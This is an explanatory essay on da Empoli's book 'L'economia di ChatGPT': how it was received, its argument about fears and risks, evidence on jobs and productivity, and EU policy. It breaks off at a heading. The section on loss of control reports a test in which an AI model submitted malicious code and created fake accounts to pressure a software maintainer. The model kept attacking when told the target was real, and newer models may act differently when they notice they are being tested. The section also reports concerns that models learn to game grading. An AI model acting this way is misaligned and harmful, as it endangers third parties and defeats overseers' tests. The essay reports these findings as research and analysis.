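# Stefano da Empoli's book "L'economia di ChatGPT"

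## What is the book, and who took notice of it?

*L'economia di ChatGPT. Tra false paure e veri rischi* ("The economy of ChatGPT: between false fears and real risks") is a 2023 book by the Italian economist Stefano da Empoli. It is about how generative AI, artificial intelligence that produces new text, images or code, will affect the economy. Da Empoli argues against both people who expect machines to replace humans with catastrophic results and people who dismiss the technology. Egea, the publishing house of Bocconi University in Milan, published the book about a year after ChatGPT's release.

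ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It had 1.2 billion users within three years, according to Federazione Nazionale dei Cavalieri del Lavoro's *Tecnologia, IA e creatività del lavoro* (2026), the programme of a workshop on AI and work. Da Empoli was writing near the start of that growth, when the mood around AI had only just improved. In *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2023), a memorandum for the Italian parliament, he recalled that before ChatGPT some people were already talking of a new "AI winter" (a period when interest and money leave the field) because self-driving cars had not arrived as promised. In Bocconi's *AI?*, an interview about the book on the university's website, he said that mainly computer scientists and other experts had put questions to generative AI until ChatGPT let anyone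 do it, with consequences that he thought people were still struggling to grasp.

The month of publication is uncertain, but the book must have appeared between the summer of 2023 and 6 December, when da Empoli presented the memorandum. He cites the book there in a footnote to a passage about a survey that the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, published that summer. The Bocconi interview is undated but fits the same period, since in it he describes the EU as still debating the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, and negotiators reached political agreement on that law in December 2023.

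The material surrounding the book includes no page count or table of contents, but some of what the book contains is certain. One chapter is about whether and how AI raises productivity. The book ends with optimism about Italy and a proposal to spend public money helping companies assess how prepared they are before they invest. The memorandum's two footnotes cite passages on talk of an AI winter and on the OECD's survey of workers.

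The book's text is not freely available online, so anyone without a copy has to learn its argument from the interview, the memorandum and a one-paragraph summary by da Empoli's own institute. All three are short and come from the author or from organisations with a stake in the book. They are good evidence of what he wanted readers to take away, but they don't show how the chapters build their case, which studies he weighed and rejected, or whether he answers objections not raised in the interview. The memorandum may also differ from the book in emphasis, because he wrote it for a parliamentary inquiry about work.

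### The author and his earlier book

Da Empoli (not to be confused with the writer Giuliano da Empoli) is president of the Istituto per la Competitività, or I-Com. The institute's notices, such as *Tecnopolis. Le macchine sono nemiche del lavoro?* (2024), describe it as a think tank founded in 2005 with offices in Rome and Brussels. He also teaches economics at Roma Tre University and belongs to the European AI Alliance, a discussion forum promoted by the European Commission. He therefore writes as an economist who works close to policymaking, and his book includes recommendations as well as analysis. It would be useful to know who finances I-Com, since its president takes positions on how strictly the EU should regulate technology companies. The documents about the book do not include this information, but the institute may disclose it elsewhere.

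*L'economia di ChatGPT* was da Empoli's second book on AI in four years. The earlier one, *Intelligenza artificiale: ultima chiamata* ("Artificial intelligence: last call"), came out in October 2019 and examined how much AI could improve Italy's competitiveness. According to the publisher's description, the hard part was getting firms throughout the economy to adopt advanced tools at a price they could afford and with the skills they needed. Small and medium-sized firms could still profit despite Italy's low level of digitalisation, but only if public institutions, civil society and business associations took on new responsibilities. The associations would have to help their members reorganise, as well as lobby in Rome or Brussels.

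Much of this carries over into the 2023 book, especially the interest in small Italian firms, but the technology and the geopolitics are new. I-Com's *Intelligenza artificiale*, a notice about the earlier book's launch in Brussels, describes the United States and China as sharing a clear lead in the race for AI. By the 2023 book, according to I-Com's summary, generative AI had put the United States clearly ahead of China, while Europe lagged and Italy still had no real strategy with its own budget. The separation of fears from risks also looks new, since the description of the 2019 book focuses on an opportunity Italy might miss and says little about fear of the technology. A book about AI for a general Italian audience could perhaps leave fear aside in 2019, but that was much harder after ChatGPT.

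### What generative AI means here

To follow the argument, readers most need the memorandum's distinction between traditional, or analytic, AI and generative AI. Traditional AI uses existing data to describe something, predict it or recommend an action. Examples are a hospital system that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's clinical data and a program that monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. Generative AI also learns from existing data, but it uses what it has learned to make something new, such as a paragraph, a picture, a piece of music or a working program. The distinction matters for jobs because writing and programming are tasks that office workers do all day.

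Products like ChatGPT are built on a foundation model, which the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, in the basic version by having it repeatedly predict how a passage continues. The same model can then be used in a chatbot, a translation service, a tool for drafting contracts or an assistant for programmers. Da Empoli stressed this flexibility in the Bocconi interview with the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. People can use it for any activity, including some that the AI Act treats as high-risk and others that it does not, so it is hard to regulate under a law that classifies AI by its uses.

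In the same interview, he also said that generative AI made up about a fifth of the AI market and, based on growth estimates for the decade, would never exceed a third. He named no source for either figure. If they were right, the book dealt with a minority of the AI market, but one that dominated public discussion. He said his aim was to refute the story people were telling about generative AI, not to argue over its share of AI.

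### Parliament and Brussels

The most formal attention came from the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. On 28 September 2023 the committee decided to hold an inquiry into AI and work, with a focus on generative AI. Hearings opened on 26 October with the labour minister, Marina Calderone, and ran until late June 2024. Da Empoli testified on 6 December 2023, the same day as dubbing trade associations, the association of private pension funds and the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti.

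An invitation to this inquiry was not rare. In *Intelligenza artificiale e mercati del lavoro*, a paper for Italy's National Council for Economics and Labour, Dagnino (2024) counted 80 witnesses by April 2024. They included 22 academic experts and professionals and 19 companies, and the rest came from employers' associations, unions, professional bodies and civil society. The committee's record lists da Empoli as president of I-Com and does not mention a book.

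It is harder to say whether his evidence made a difference. In March 2025 the committee approved its concluding document, the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), which runs to more than forty pages and covers da Empoli's testimony in one paragraph. That paragraph reports his view that workers with mid-level skills were the most exposed to replacement, his call for investment in digital skills and his reference to a study of customer service staff. The study does not appear in his written memorandum, so the committee's staff evidently summarised what he said aloud. The document does not mention the book, which he had cited only in the memorandum's footnotes.

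The document's conclusions name no witnesses, but one passage resembles da Empoli's memorandum. In it, the committee predicts growing demand for specialists in AI and machine learning, cybersecurity analysts, digital transformation specialists and robotics engineers. Da Empoli lists the same four occupations in the same order. Immediately afterwards, the committee warns of a gap between the skills in demand and the skills available. Da Empoli gives the same warning a few paragraphs after his list.

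The resemblance makes it plausible that the staff borrowed from da Empoli's text, but does not prove it. He had taken the list from a 2023 World Economic Forum report, which the committee could have read for itself and which IBM's representatives had also quoted at a hearing in November. His footnote credits the warning about skills to the labour minister's testimony to the same committee.

The general direction of the committee's conclusions doesn't show whether da Empoli influenced them. The committee advised against overly alarmist forecasts about employment, and da Empoli would have agreed, but Dagnino found that the dominant view at the hearings also rejected the prospect of mass technological unemployment. The link to the builders' association Ance is much more specific. Ance's *Impatto IA nel mondo del lavoro* (2025) reported that the committee had accepted several of the association's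 proposals, including wider use of protective equipment with built-in AI, and the conclusions do recommend this. They contain nothing as recognisable that links them to da Empoli.

Seven weeks after the hearing, on 24 January 2024, he presented the book to a panel. According to I-Com, the speakers were Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators on the AI Act; Lucilla Sioli, the European Commission's director for artificial intelligence and digital industry; and Alberto La Bella, who coordinated telecommunications and transport at Italy's permanent representation to the EU. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act the month before, and Parliament adopted the law in March.

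I-Com organised the event with a partner called Digitalians, and its account lists the speakers and summarises the book but doesn't report anything they said about it. Their attendance is also weak evidence of enthusiasm for this book in particular, because da Empoli had attracted similar guests before. When he launched the 2019 book in Brussels, I-Com recorded a discussion with Irene Tinagli, who then chaired the European Parliament's economic affairs committee, and Roberto Viola, the director general of the Commission department where Sioli works. The two events show that da Empoli has good access to European officials and had it well before ChatGPT existed.

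### Engineers and the press

The Consiglio Nazionale degli Ingegneri (CNI), the national council of Italy's engineers, also took an interest. It put da Empoli on the programme of an evening event at its Rome headquarters on 18 September 2024, titled "Tecnopolis. Are machines the enemies of work?". Alberto Romagnoli, the council member responsible for communication, was to interview him. The book was at least nine months old by then, and the invitation suggests that engineers, who have an obvious stake in automation, were still interested in its subject. No account of the conversation has been found.

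The event produced a little publicity, including the most flattering description of the book anywhere. Informazione.it's *Tecnopolis. Le macchine sono nemiche del lavoro?*, which the site ran among its press releases on 10 September, credits da Empoli with the first Italian guide to correct information on the phenomenon and ranks him among the country's leading experts on digital matters. The same wording appeared elsewhere over the following week. CNI's *Tecnopolis* press cutting, from the news site ildenaro.it, repeats the release almost word for word. CNI also kept a copy from a regional magazine and another cutting labelled "press release" at the top. Because these pages all reproduce one announcement, they don't count as independent opinions of the book.

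The claim to be first is also doubtful. *Uno nessuno ChatGPT* (Cupini, De Santo and colleagues, 2023) gave Italian readers a guide to ChatGPT's uses, limits and social consequences in July 2023. Da Empoli's book discusses a study that only came out that summer, so it very probably appeared later. It may still have been the first Italian book on the *economics* of generative AI, but that claim is not in the release, and nobody seems to have checked it.

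That leaves the Bocconi interview, which appeared in English and, as Bocconi's *L'AI?*, in Italian. Bocconi owns Egea, the book's publisher, and the introduction is warm, but the questions are better than that connection would suggest. The interviewer asks whether productivity still matters as a measure when so much of the economy is immaterial goods and services. Near the end, after da Empoli explains why small Italian firms should find it easy to adapt, the interviewer replies that ageing owners and poor management have held back change in exactly those firms. This is the only objection to the book's argument on record, and da Empoli concedes it at once.

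People who make or influence policy paid attention to the book. No review in a national newspaper or academic journal has surfaced, and apparently no critic tested its claims in print.

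## Which fears does the book call false, and which risks real?

In the Bocconi interview, da Empoli said people get AI wrong in two ways. Some overestimate AI tools so much that they foresee machines replacing humans, with catastrophic results. Others trivialise the technology and bring up its limitations and errors at every opportunity. He would rather start by working out what to ask generative AI and what kind of answers to expect.

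Da Empoli argues that people who expect disaster from AI make the same mistake as people who expect miracles, because both believe that the machines can do far more than they can. An accurate account of what AI can do should therefore calm both the fear and the excitement. This differs from the more familiar split with which the interviewer had introduced the book, between "doomers" who fear AI and "boomers" who exalt it. Da Empoli's argument depends heavily on the claim that both groups overestimate the machines, and that claim gets weaker as the machines become more capable.

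His memorandum for the Camera dei deputati helps explain what he means by asking the right questions. He wrote there that, since the arrival of generative AI, writing good prompts (the instructions a user types) matters much more than writing code. Someone who asks a chatbot the same thing several times will very probably get different responses, so the advantage goes to whoever can get the most effective answers. Unlike the trivialisers, who dismiss the tool because of its errors, he sees them as a reason to learn how it works.

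This advice leaves out the time and effort that so much asking takes. In *Critica di Chatgpt*, a critical book that grew out of a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi (2025) describe using ChatGPT to write abstracts of their own articles. They had to refine the request several times before they were even partly satisfied, and wondered whether they could have written the abstracts faster and better themselves. The models have improved a lot since then, but users still have to check the answers.

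### Two supporting points

Da Empoli's remark about a new "AI winter" is a good warning against confident forecasts by either enthusiasts or skeptics. Enthusiasts had promised too much, and the people who were then writing AI off, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, had underestimated it. But this episode can't show which of today's forecasts is wrong.

The market-share argument is weaker. Da Empoli's forecast that generative AI would never exceed a third of the AI market is a fair reminder that hospitals, banks and network operators were already using other kinds of AI. But market share measures spending, which is a poor guide to what a technology can do or how much damage it could cause. The most dangerous technology in an industry could account for a small part of its sales.

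He also gave no definition of generative AI with the figures, so nobody can properly check the forecast. If a bank uses a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to predict which customers will repay their loans, the spending could be counted as generative AI or not.

### The risks he names

The memorandum has a short list of risks, which da Empoli introduces as ethical and legal challenges raised by AI, especially generative AI. People could use AI-generated content to spread disinformation or to make deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. AI also poses risks to security and privacy. AI systems reach decisions in ways that outsiders can't inspect, and some people may have less access to the technology than others. Finally, automating some tasks may change the labour market.

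He does not rank these risks or estimate how likely they are. He discusses only the effects on work in any detail, as one would expect in evidence to a labour committee. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he describes how AI can also improve security by helping companies detect intrusions and respond to them faster. The book may well treat all of this at greater length.

I-Com's summary of the book adds a different kind of risk, that Europe and Italy will fall behind. Da Empoli returned to this worry in an article in L'Espresso (2026) on 8 May. He called it right to fight to stop AI from impoverishing people and communities, but added that people, regions and countries that give up its opportunities out of fear or ignorance will suffer for it anyway. On this view, false fears do economic harm by keeping people from using the technology. He made the remark after the book came out, but it fits the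 subtitle and would explain why an economist spends so much effort arguing against fear.

### Extinction and loss of control

Da Empoli could have meant human extinction or only mass unemployment when he spoke of "catastrophic results". Machines replacing humans sounds more like unemployment, and in the memorandum the pessimistic story about AI is that it will replace workers on a massive scale. But many readers in late 2023 would also have thought of extinction, because two famous warnings had appeared that spring.

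The earlier one was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, were among the first to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Santangelo and colleagues put the eventual number at about 33,000. The letter warned that AI was already spreading disinformation, which da Empoli also lists, and that later systems might outsmart and replace people.

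On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. L'Indipendente's *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale* translated the sentence into Italian and criticised it for offering no proposals.

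Da Empoli mentions neither warning in the interview or the memorandum, and I-Com's summary omits both. No comment of his on extinction or loss of human control has turned up from 2025 or 2026. His remark in L'Espresso is about people and countries losing out economically. It would therefore be wrong to quote him as denying that AI could cause extinction, although a reader could easily take his argument that way.

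Taken that way, the argument has a gap. People who worry about extinction make two claims: that AI systems will become very capable, and that very capable systems may pursue goals nobody intended. Showing that enthusiasts exaggerate what ChatGPT can do is relevant to the first claim, at least for a while, but not to the second. Bengio, as Santangelo and colleagues summarise him, worries about systems that act on their own, such as ones built to seek positive reinforcement whatever the practical consequences. Developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and the system may learn to get the reward in ways they didn't want. This could happen even if every AI product on sale in 2023 was overrated, and it could cause more harm as systems become more capable.

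Tafani (2024), in *A chi serve l'intelligenza artificiale*, an essay against AI hype, borrows an example from Wittgenstein about a parent who asks a babysitter to keep a child amused. The parent doesn't expect to come home and find the child setting fire to the curtains or throwing knives at the cat, even if the child enjoys it and nobody had forbidden it. People use shared common sense to fill in such instructions. Tafani argues that nobody has managed to give machines this common sense, so they are less intelligent than their sellers pretend. But Bengio fears roughly the same thing, a powerful system that carries out an instruction without understanding what people meant by it.

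The best reply on da Empoli's behalf is that policy has to deal with present and measurable effects first, because governments have limited time and expertise. Deepfakes and opaque decisions already have victims, and officials can find out whether a law against them works. In 2023 nobody could measure the probability of extinction. Santangelo and colleagues mention a survey of about 700 specialists, cited by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which 48% put it at 10%, but these were opinions and gave a parliament little basis for action.

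This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not show that the fear is false. It is also a risky rule for dangers that we can measure only when it is late to act. The two kinds of work also compete less than the reply implies, since the people who test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks can also test whether it does things its developers did not intend.

### Italian critics who reject the extinction story

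Other Italian writers dismissed the extinction warnings more directly than da Empoli did, and for different reasons. Walter Ferri, who wrote the L'Indipendente article, accused AI executives of hypocrisy, saying they propose new rules only as long as the rules don't hurt their own business. He gave the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called for regulation while complaining about the AI Act. Ferri argued that talk of extinction makes the products already on the market look safe and distracts lawmakers from murky handling of training data and from the power of a few companies. He made the same complaint two years later in *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025), about a call to ban AI far more capable than humans.

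Tafani's essay gives a reason to distrust dramatic stories about AI in general, though it does not discuss extinction. She writes that investors only need people to believe a technology works for long enough to earn a return, whether or not it does. The prospect of machines that can replace everybody also weakens workers when they bargain with employers. In an earlier article, which Santangelo and colleagues discuss at length, she argued that large technology companies use the ethics of AI as a decoy. It lets them show concern for grand moral questions and carry on as before, when people need enforceable law.

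Santangelo and colleagues also borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, an American professor of science and technology studies. They use it for alarm that focuses on an imagined future and distracts from the harm technology does now. They admit it is hard to say whether the pause letter contains some truth, because the most frightening technologies it describes don't exist yet. But they are sure such letters do more harm than good, since they hide what AI already does to workers, users and the environment.

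These critics agree with da Empoli that the fear begins with overestimating the machines, but their priorities are nearly the opposite of his. He wants firms to learn to use AI, while they want to know who builds it, who profits and who is harmed. The harms they consider real include the treatment of badly paid workers who label data and filter out violent material, the environmental damage from computing, and business models that rely on surveillance. Da Empoli's memorandum covers little of this apart from privacy. The critics think AI's effects on society are large and mostly bad, so it would be unfair to say they trivialise it. Da Empoli might still say so, because they dwell on its mistakes.

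None of them was reviewing his book. Santangelo and colleagues cite it in their introduction as one of four works that seriously try to explain why people should adapt to AI. They don't examine his argument separately, but attribute to the four works as a group the view that AI will raise productivity without taking away jobs and that the free market will offer it to everyone at affordable prices. This only partly fits da Empoli, who warns about unequal access and wants public money to help small firms.

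The critics' own case has two weak points. First, it relies heavily on motives. A company's financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. In some cases, there is also no such motive. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

The other is their low estimate of what AI can do. Tafani (2025), in *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*, still classed every AI system in use as narrow, meaning able to perform only one or a few specific tasks. Da Empoli was closer to the truth in 2023 when he said that GPT-4 could serve any activity. By May 2026 the dispute had reached the mailing list behind *Critica di ChatGPT*, where members argued over an open letter that called for a "realistic vision" of AI. Beppe (2026), in *Re*, a message to the list, refused to sign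 it. He wrote that AI certainly works differently from the human brain, but that what counts is whether it can do the tasks people give it. He called the campaign against AI a rearguard battle.

### What had changed by late 2026

The clearest change is in what AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work with answers that can be checked, so the numbers don't carry over directly to work such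 as running a company. But they make it much harder to explain fear of AI as simply overestimating the machines.

There is now also some evidence of unintended behaviour from one case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted.

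The follow-up was in some ways more worrying than the incident. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, its attack rate did not fall. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a lack of the common sense that Tafani wrote about does not fully explain the behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test. One such incident is a very long way from human extinction, but it does show that a capable system can pursue a task by means its developers reject. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

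Some prominent researchers have become more alarmed. Forbes Australia, in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), reported on lectures in Toronto where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. These are forecasts, and AI experts have made bad ones before. But da Empoli's argument about exaggeration doesn't address Christiano's concern about what models learn to aim for.

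In 2023, the argument for putting present and measurable effects first was a reason to leave loss of control for later. Researchers can now provoke misconduct by models in tests, count how often it happens and compare the results across models. By the same rule, loss of control would belong on da Empoli's list of real risks, alongside deepfakes and privacy.

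## What does it expect for jobs and productivity, and was it right?

Da Empoli expects AI to eliminate some jobs, create others and change how most people work. In his memorandum for the Camera dei deputati, he described two scenarios. In the hopeful one, AI takes over parts of people's jobs and makes workers more productive, with few job losses overall and serious hardship only in particular sectors. In the pessimistic one, it replaces workers on a massive scale, especially those who do routine intellectual work. He leans towards the hopeful scenario, but only if employers use AI to help their workers rather than to replace them.

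### How AI can both destroy and create jobs

Da Empoli uses the OECD's list of three effects that AI can have on employment. The displacement effect lowers demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect raises it when cheaper production expands output. The reinstatement effect also raises it, when technology creates new tasks for people.

In a hypothetical translation agency with 100 workers, software takes over a fifth of the work. Each worker can now complete 25% more pages, so 80 of them can produce the old output and the other 20 jobs are at risk from this displacement effect. But the agency also lowers its prices and receives 25% more orders, so it needs all 100 workers again because of the productivity effect. If it then hires five people to check the software's output, a job that didn't exist before, the reinstatement effect brings the total to 105.

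The result depends heavily on how much orders grow. With 10% more orders the agency would need 88 translators, and with 50% more it would need 120. Demand for some services can grow a lot when they get cheaper, but demand for others, such as tax returns, is unlikely to grow much.

Economists therefore can't work out the total effect on jobs from theory alone. *Impatto economico dei nuovi modelli di intelligenza artificiale* (Catenacci and Velpi, 2024), a note for the Italian Treasury, reported that AI could replace labour at least partly in 30% of jobs, but that the other two effects might offset this partly, fully or more than fully. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reported that empirical studies still could not determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest.

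### People with machines against machines alone

Da Empoli gives his own view in the memorandum's conclusion. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine people competing against machines, since people's chances will gradually shrink. He sees the important contest as between people helped by machines and people or machines working alone. If employers see AI as a substitute for workers, it could lead to high unemployment, or to low wages as workers compete with the cost of the machines. If they see it as a complement, people will do different things from before, and on average both workers and firms will gain, which he calls a manageable transition.

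He also cites David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who had told the Financial Times that generative AI could be the first kind of automation to reduce inequality. Because it works with language, it can imitate more advanced skills than earlier machines could. For example, a paralegal with a good AI tool might do some work that only a lawyer could do before. Da Empoli adds that it is up to people to work out how best to use the technology.

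In practice, that means teaching people to work with AI. Da Empoli claims that asking good questions now matters more than coding. He concludes that success depends less on technology than on how companies organise themselves and on each worker's basic skills. Employers should pay for the training, with public help for the smallest firms.

The distinction between substitute and complement is useful, but the argument has gaps. People helped by machines will beat machines alone only while the people still add something. Da Empoli gives no reason to expect this to last, and in METR's tests models complete software tasks by themselves. He also writes as if society will choose how to use AI, but individual employers will make most of the decisions. An employer who can save money by replacing staff has little reason to consider the effect on unemployment.

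Catenacci and Velpi also raise a problem that makes their outlook much less cheerful than Autor's. They argue that people who use AI at work continually pass knowledge to the companies that own the models, so workers' skills gradually become part of those models. If so, a worker who uses AI as a complement today may be helping to build a substitute. They also expect a larger share of income to go to the owners of capital, and think the gap between high and low earners could widen.

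### The evidence he had in 2023

Most of the figures in the memorandum come from surveys. The OECD surveyed 5,300 workers and more than 2,000 firms in 2022. Da Empoli reports that 63% of the workers said AI had made their work more enjoyable, which he attributes to AI taking over dull or dangerous tasks. But three in five feared losing their job entirely to AI within ten years, and people who already worked with AI were especially worried. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so these workers were mostly describing older kinds of AI.

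Employers were more optimistic. Almost 75% of the companies in the World Economic Forum's 2023 survey expected to adopt AI. Half of the organisations thought it would create jobs and a quarter thought it would destroy them. These are shares of organisations, not jobs, so a bank that plans to cut thousands of people counts the same as a firm that plans to hire ten.

Da Empoli describes the forecasts from McKinsey, the consulting company, as far from catastrophic. Only 8% of the organisations in its August 2023 survey expected to shrink their workforce by more than a fifth, while 30% expected little or no change. These figures leave out the other 62% of respondents, some of whom may have expected smaller cuts. Service operations, which include customer support, were the only part of the business where a majority (54%) expected to have fewer staff within three years.

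He also cites an International Labour Organization study from the same month, which concluded that AI would only partly automate most jobs and was more likely to change them than to replace them. The study estimated AI's potential effects, and the surveys of employers recorded what managers expected, often before they had much experience with generative AI, so neither could show what would happen to employment.

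The memorandum's only figures on what Italian firms had done with AI come from INAPP, a public research institute, which found in 2022 that 1.2% of them had invested in it. These firms were 2% more likely to look for highly qualified staff, and the investment had no effect on their demand for other workers. This fits the hopeful view, but it covers very few firms, and again the technology was mostly not generative AI.

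### What has happened to jobs since

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or speed up. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. Da Empoli was therefore right to doubt that AI would quickly replace workers on a massive scale.

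Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

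The same economists also tested a distinction very close to da Empoli's. They used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, which separate requests that hand a task to the AI from requests where a person works on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task itself, but employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where AI mostly helps people. This is the best evidence that da Empoli chose the right distinction in 2023.

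Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results do not prove that AI caused the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations. These occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference halved to 9 points when the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had a degree. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Education could be the real explanation, or AI could be causing the gap through its effect on graduates, who do much of the work that AI can do.

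The French results are similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the drop is 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) put the fall in junior hiring in office jobs at 28%.

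Canada is a counterexample. CityNews reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI might replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. Hiring also fell in jobs that involve a lot of coding, but Mehdi thought firms might have hired too many programmers in 2020 and 2021.

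The Bank of Canada still found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI than in other occupations. Workers in the exposed occupations were no more likely to lose or leave their jobs, however. The bank measured this change from 2019, so some of it must have begun before ChatGPT.

### Who gains from working with AI?

So far, this evidence gives little support to the hope that AI will reduce inequality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates know. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice, which AI has more trouble copying. If this is right, AI's ability to imitate higher skills, which made Autor optimistic, could make it harder for young people to begin a career. There is no sign yet of the squeeze on wages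 that da Empoli feared, since employment has changed but base pay has not.

It also shows a weakness in his remedy. Training paid for by employers only helps people who already have a job, so it doesn't help a 23-year-old whom no firm has hired, even one who is good at asking a chatbot questions.

Even workers who keep their jobs may not enjoy working with the machines. For *L'Intelligenza Artificiale e l'organizzazione del lavoro nelle fabbriche digitali* (2026), Como held focus groups with about thirty union delegates from six large Italian factories. She concluded that new technology had made the work more intense and broken it into smaller pieces. She called the result "hyper-Taylorism", after the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements. Her findings contrast with the 63% in the OECD survey who enjoyed their work more. Como is an official of the delegates' union, and she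 studied AI together with robots and other digital systems, so her findings can't isolate the effects of generative AI. But they suggest that a technology can complement labour, in the economist's sense, and still be unpleasant to work with.

### Productivity and the speed of change

Da Empoli cares about productivity partly because of Italy's experience. In the Bocconi interview, he said that Italy's decline over the past thirty years was closely linked to its stagnant productivity. He granted that one could debate social costs, distribution and sustainability, but called productivity the basis of an efficient economy.

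In the memorandum, he cites McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add between 0.1 and 0.6% a year to labour productivity until 2040. Over the 17 years from 2023, this compounds to about 2% at the low end and 11% at the high end. Someone who produced €100 of goods and services an hour in 2023 would produce roughly €102 or €111 in 2040 because of AI. The larger gain would be very welcome in a country with almost no productivity growth, but the smaller one would hardly be noticeable. McKinsey said the result depended on how fast firms adopted the technology and on what workers did with the time it saved.

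Da Empoli expected generative AI's effects to come faster than those of electricity or information technology. He told Bocconi that it doesn't need huge investment in infrastructure, but that firms have to rethink how they organise work. He thought everyone would try it, but only those quickest to change their mindset would use it well.

The claim about investment is true only of using AI. Building it is extremely expensive, and a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot pays only a tiny part of that cost. *Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro nel tempo della AI-based Economy*, Cucchiara's memorandum for the same parliamentary inquiry, put the cost of the systems of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, which only the big technology companies had been able to afford. Catenacci and Velpi wrote of established companies that could invest billions in computing power.

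Rita Cucchiara, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, also explained why some users need to invest more than others. Lawyers, journalists and managers could already use ready-made tools. Manufacturers could buy the basic components, but each needed a system designed around its own production, because manufacturers couldn't risk sharing their know-how. Da Empoli's claim therefore fits offices better than factories, which matters because Italy has so much manufacturing.

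Da Empoli was right that firms would take up the technology quickly. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France between February and April 2026, and found that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, including firms that were only experimenting. But only 31% of the users, or about 21% of all firms of that size, had seen any gain in productivity more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Genre and Parpais concluded, much as da Empoli had in 2023, that the main challenge was no longer adopting AI but using it to improve how firms are organised and how well they perform.

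The French firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In a separate Banque de France (2026) analysis of the euro area, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect their workforces to grow faster. These results are only expectations, as in 2023, and they can both be right, since successful firms may be more likely both to hire and to be able to afford to experiment with AI.

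## What does it want from Europe and Italy?

Da Empoli wants the EU to avoid rigid rules for the models behind generative AI, and he wants Italy to spend public money preparing its small firms to use AI. He said this while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and enough has happened since to test most of his reasons.

### Why Brussels regulates

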